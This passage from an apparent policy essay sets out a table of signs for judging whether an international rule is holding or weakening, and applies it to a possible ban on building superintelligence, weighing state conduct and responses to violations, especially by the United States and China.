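| Excuses | A government that breaks the rule claims an exception | It calls the rule itself foolish |
| Law | Statutes define the forbidden act and set penalties | New declarations use softer verbs than old ones |
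| Institutions | Inspectors have a budget and access to unreleased models | States renew the talks without deciding anything |
| Conduct | A company or army stops something it wanted to do, and outsiders can confirm it | It gives up only what it had no use for |
| Response to violations | Governments impose costs even on an ally | Researchers report a violation and nothing happens |

No single row is enough, because the rule on submarines would have passed the test of law in 1936, and Brazil's scores show how badly outsiders can misjudge conduct. For a ban on superintelligence, the rows on conduct and violations deserve the most weight, and the United States and China are the countries to watch. If a hundred other governments passed strict laws against building it, an observer would still learn little about whether those two would stop.
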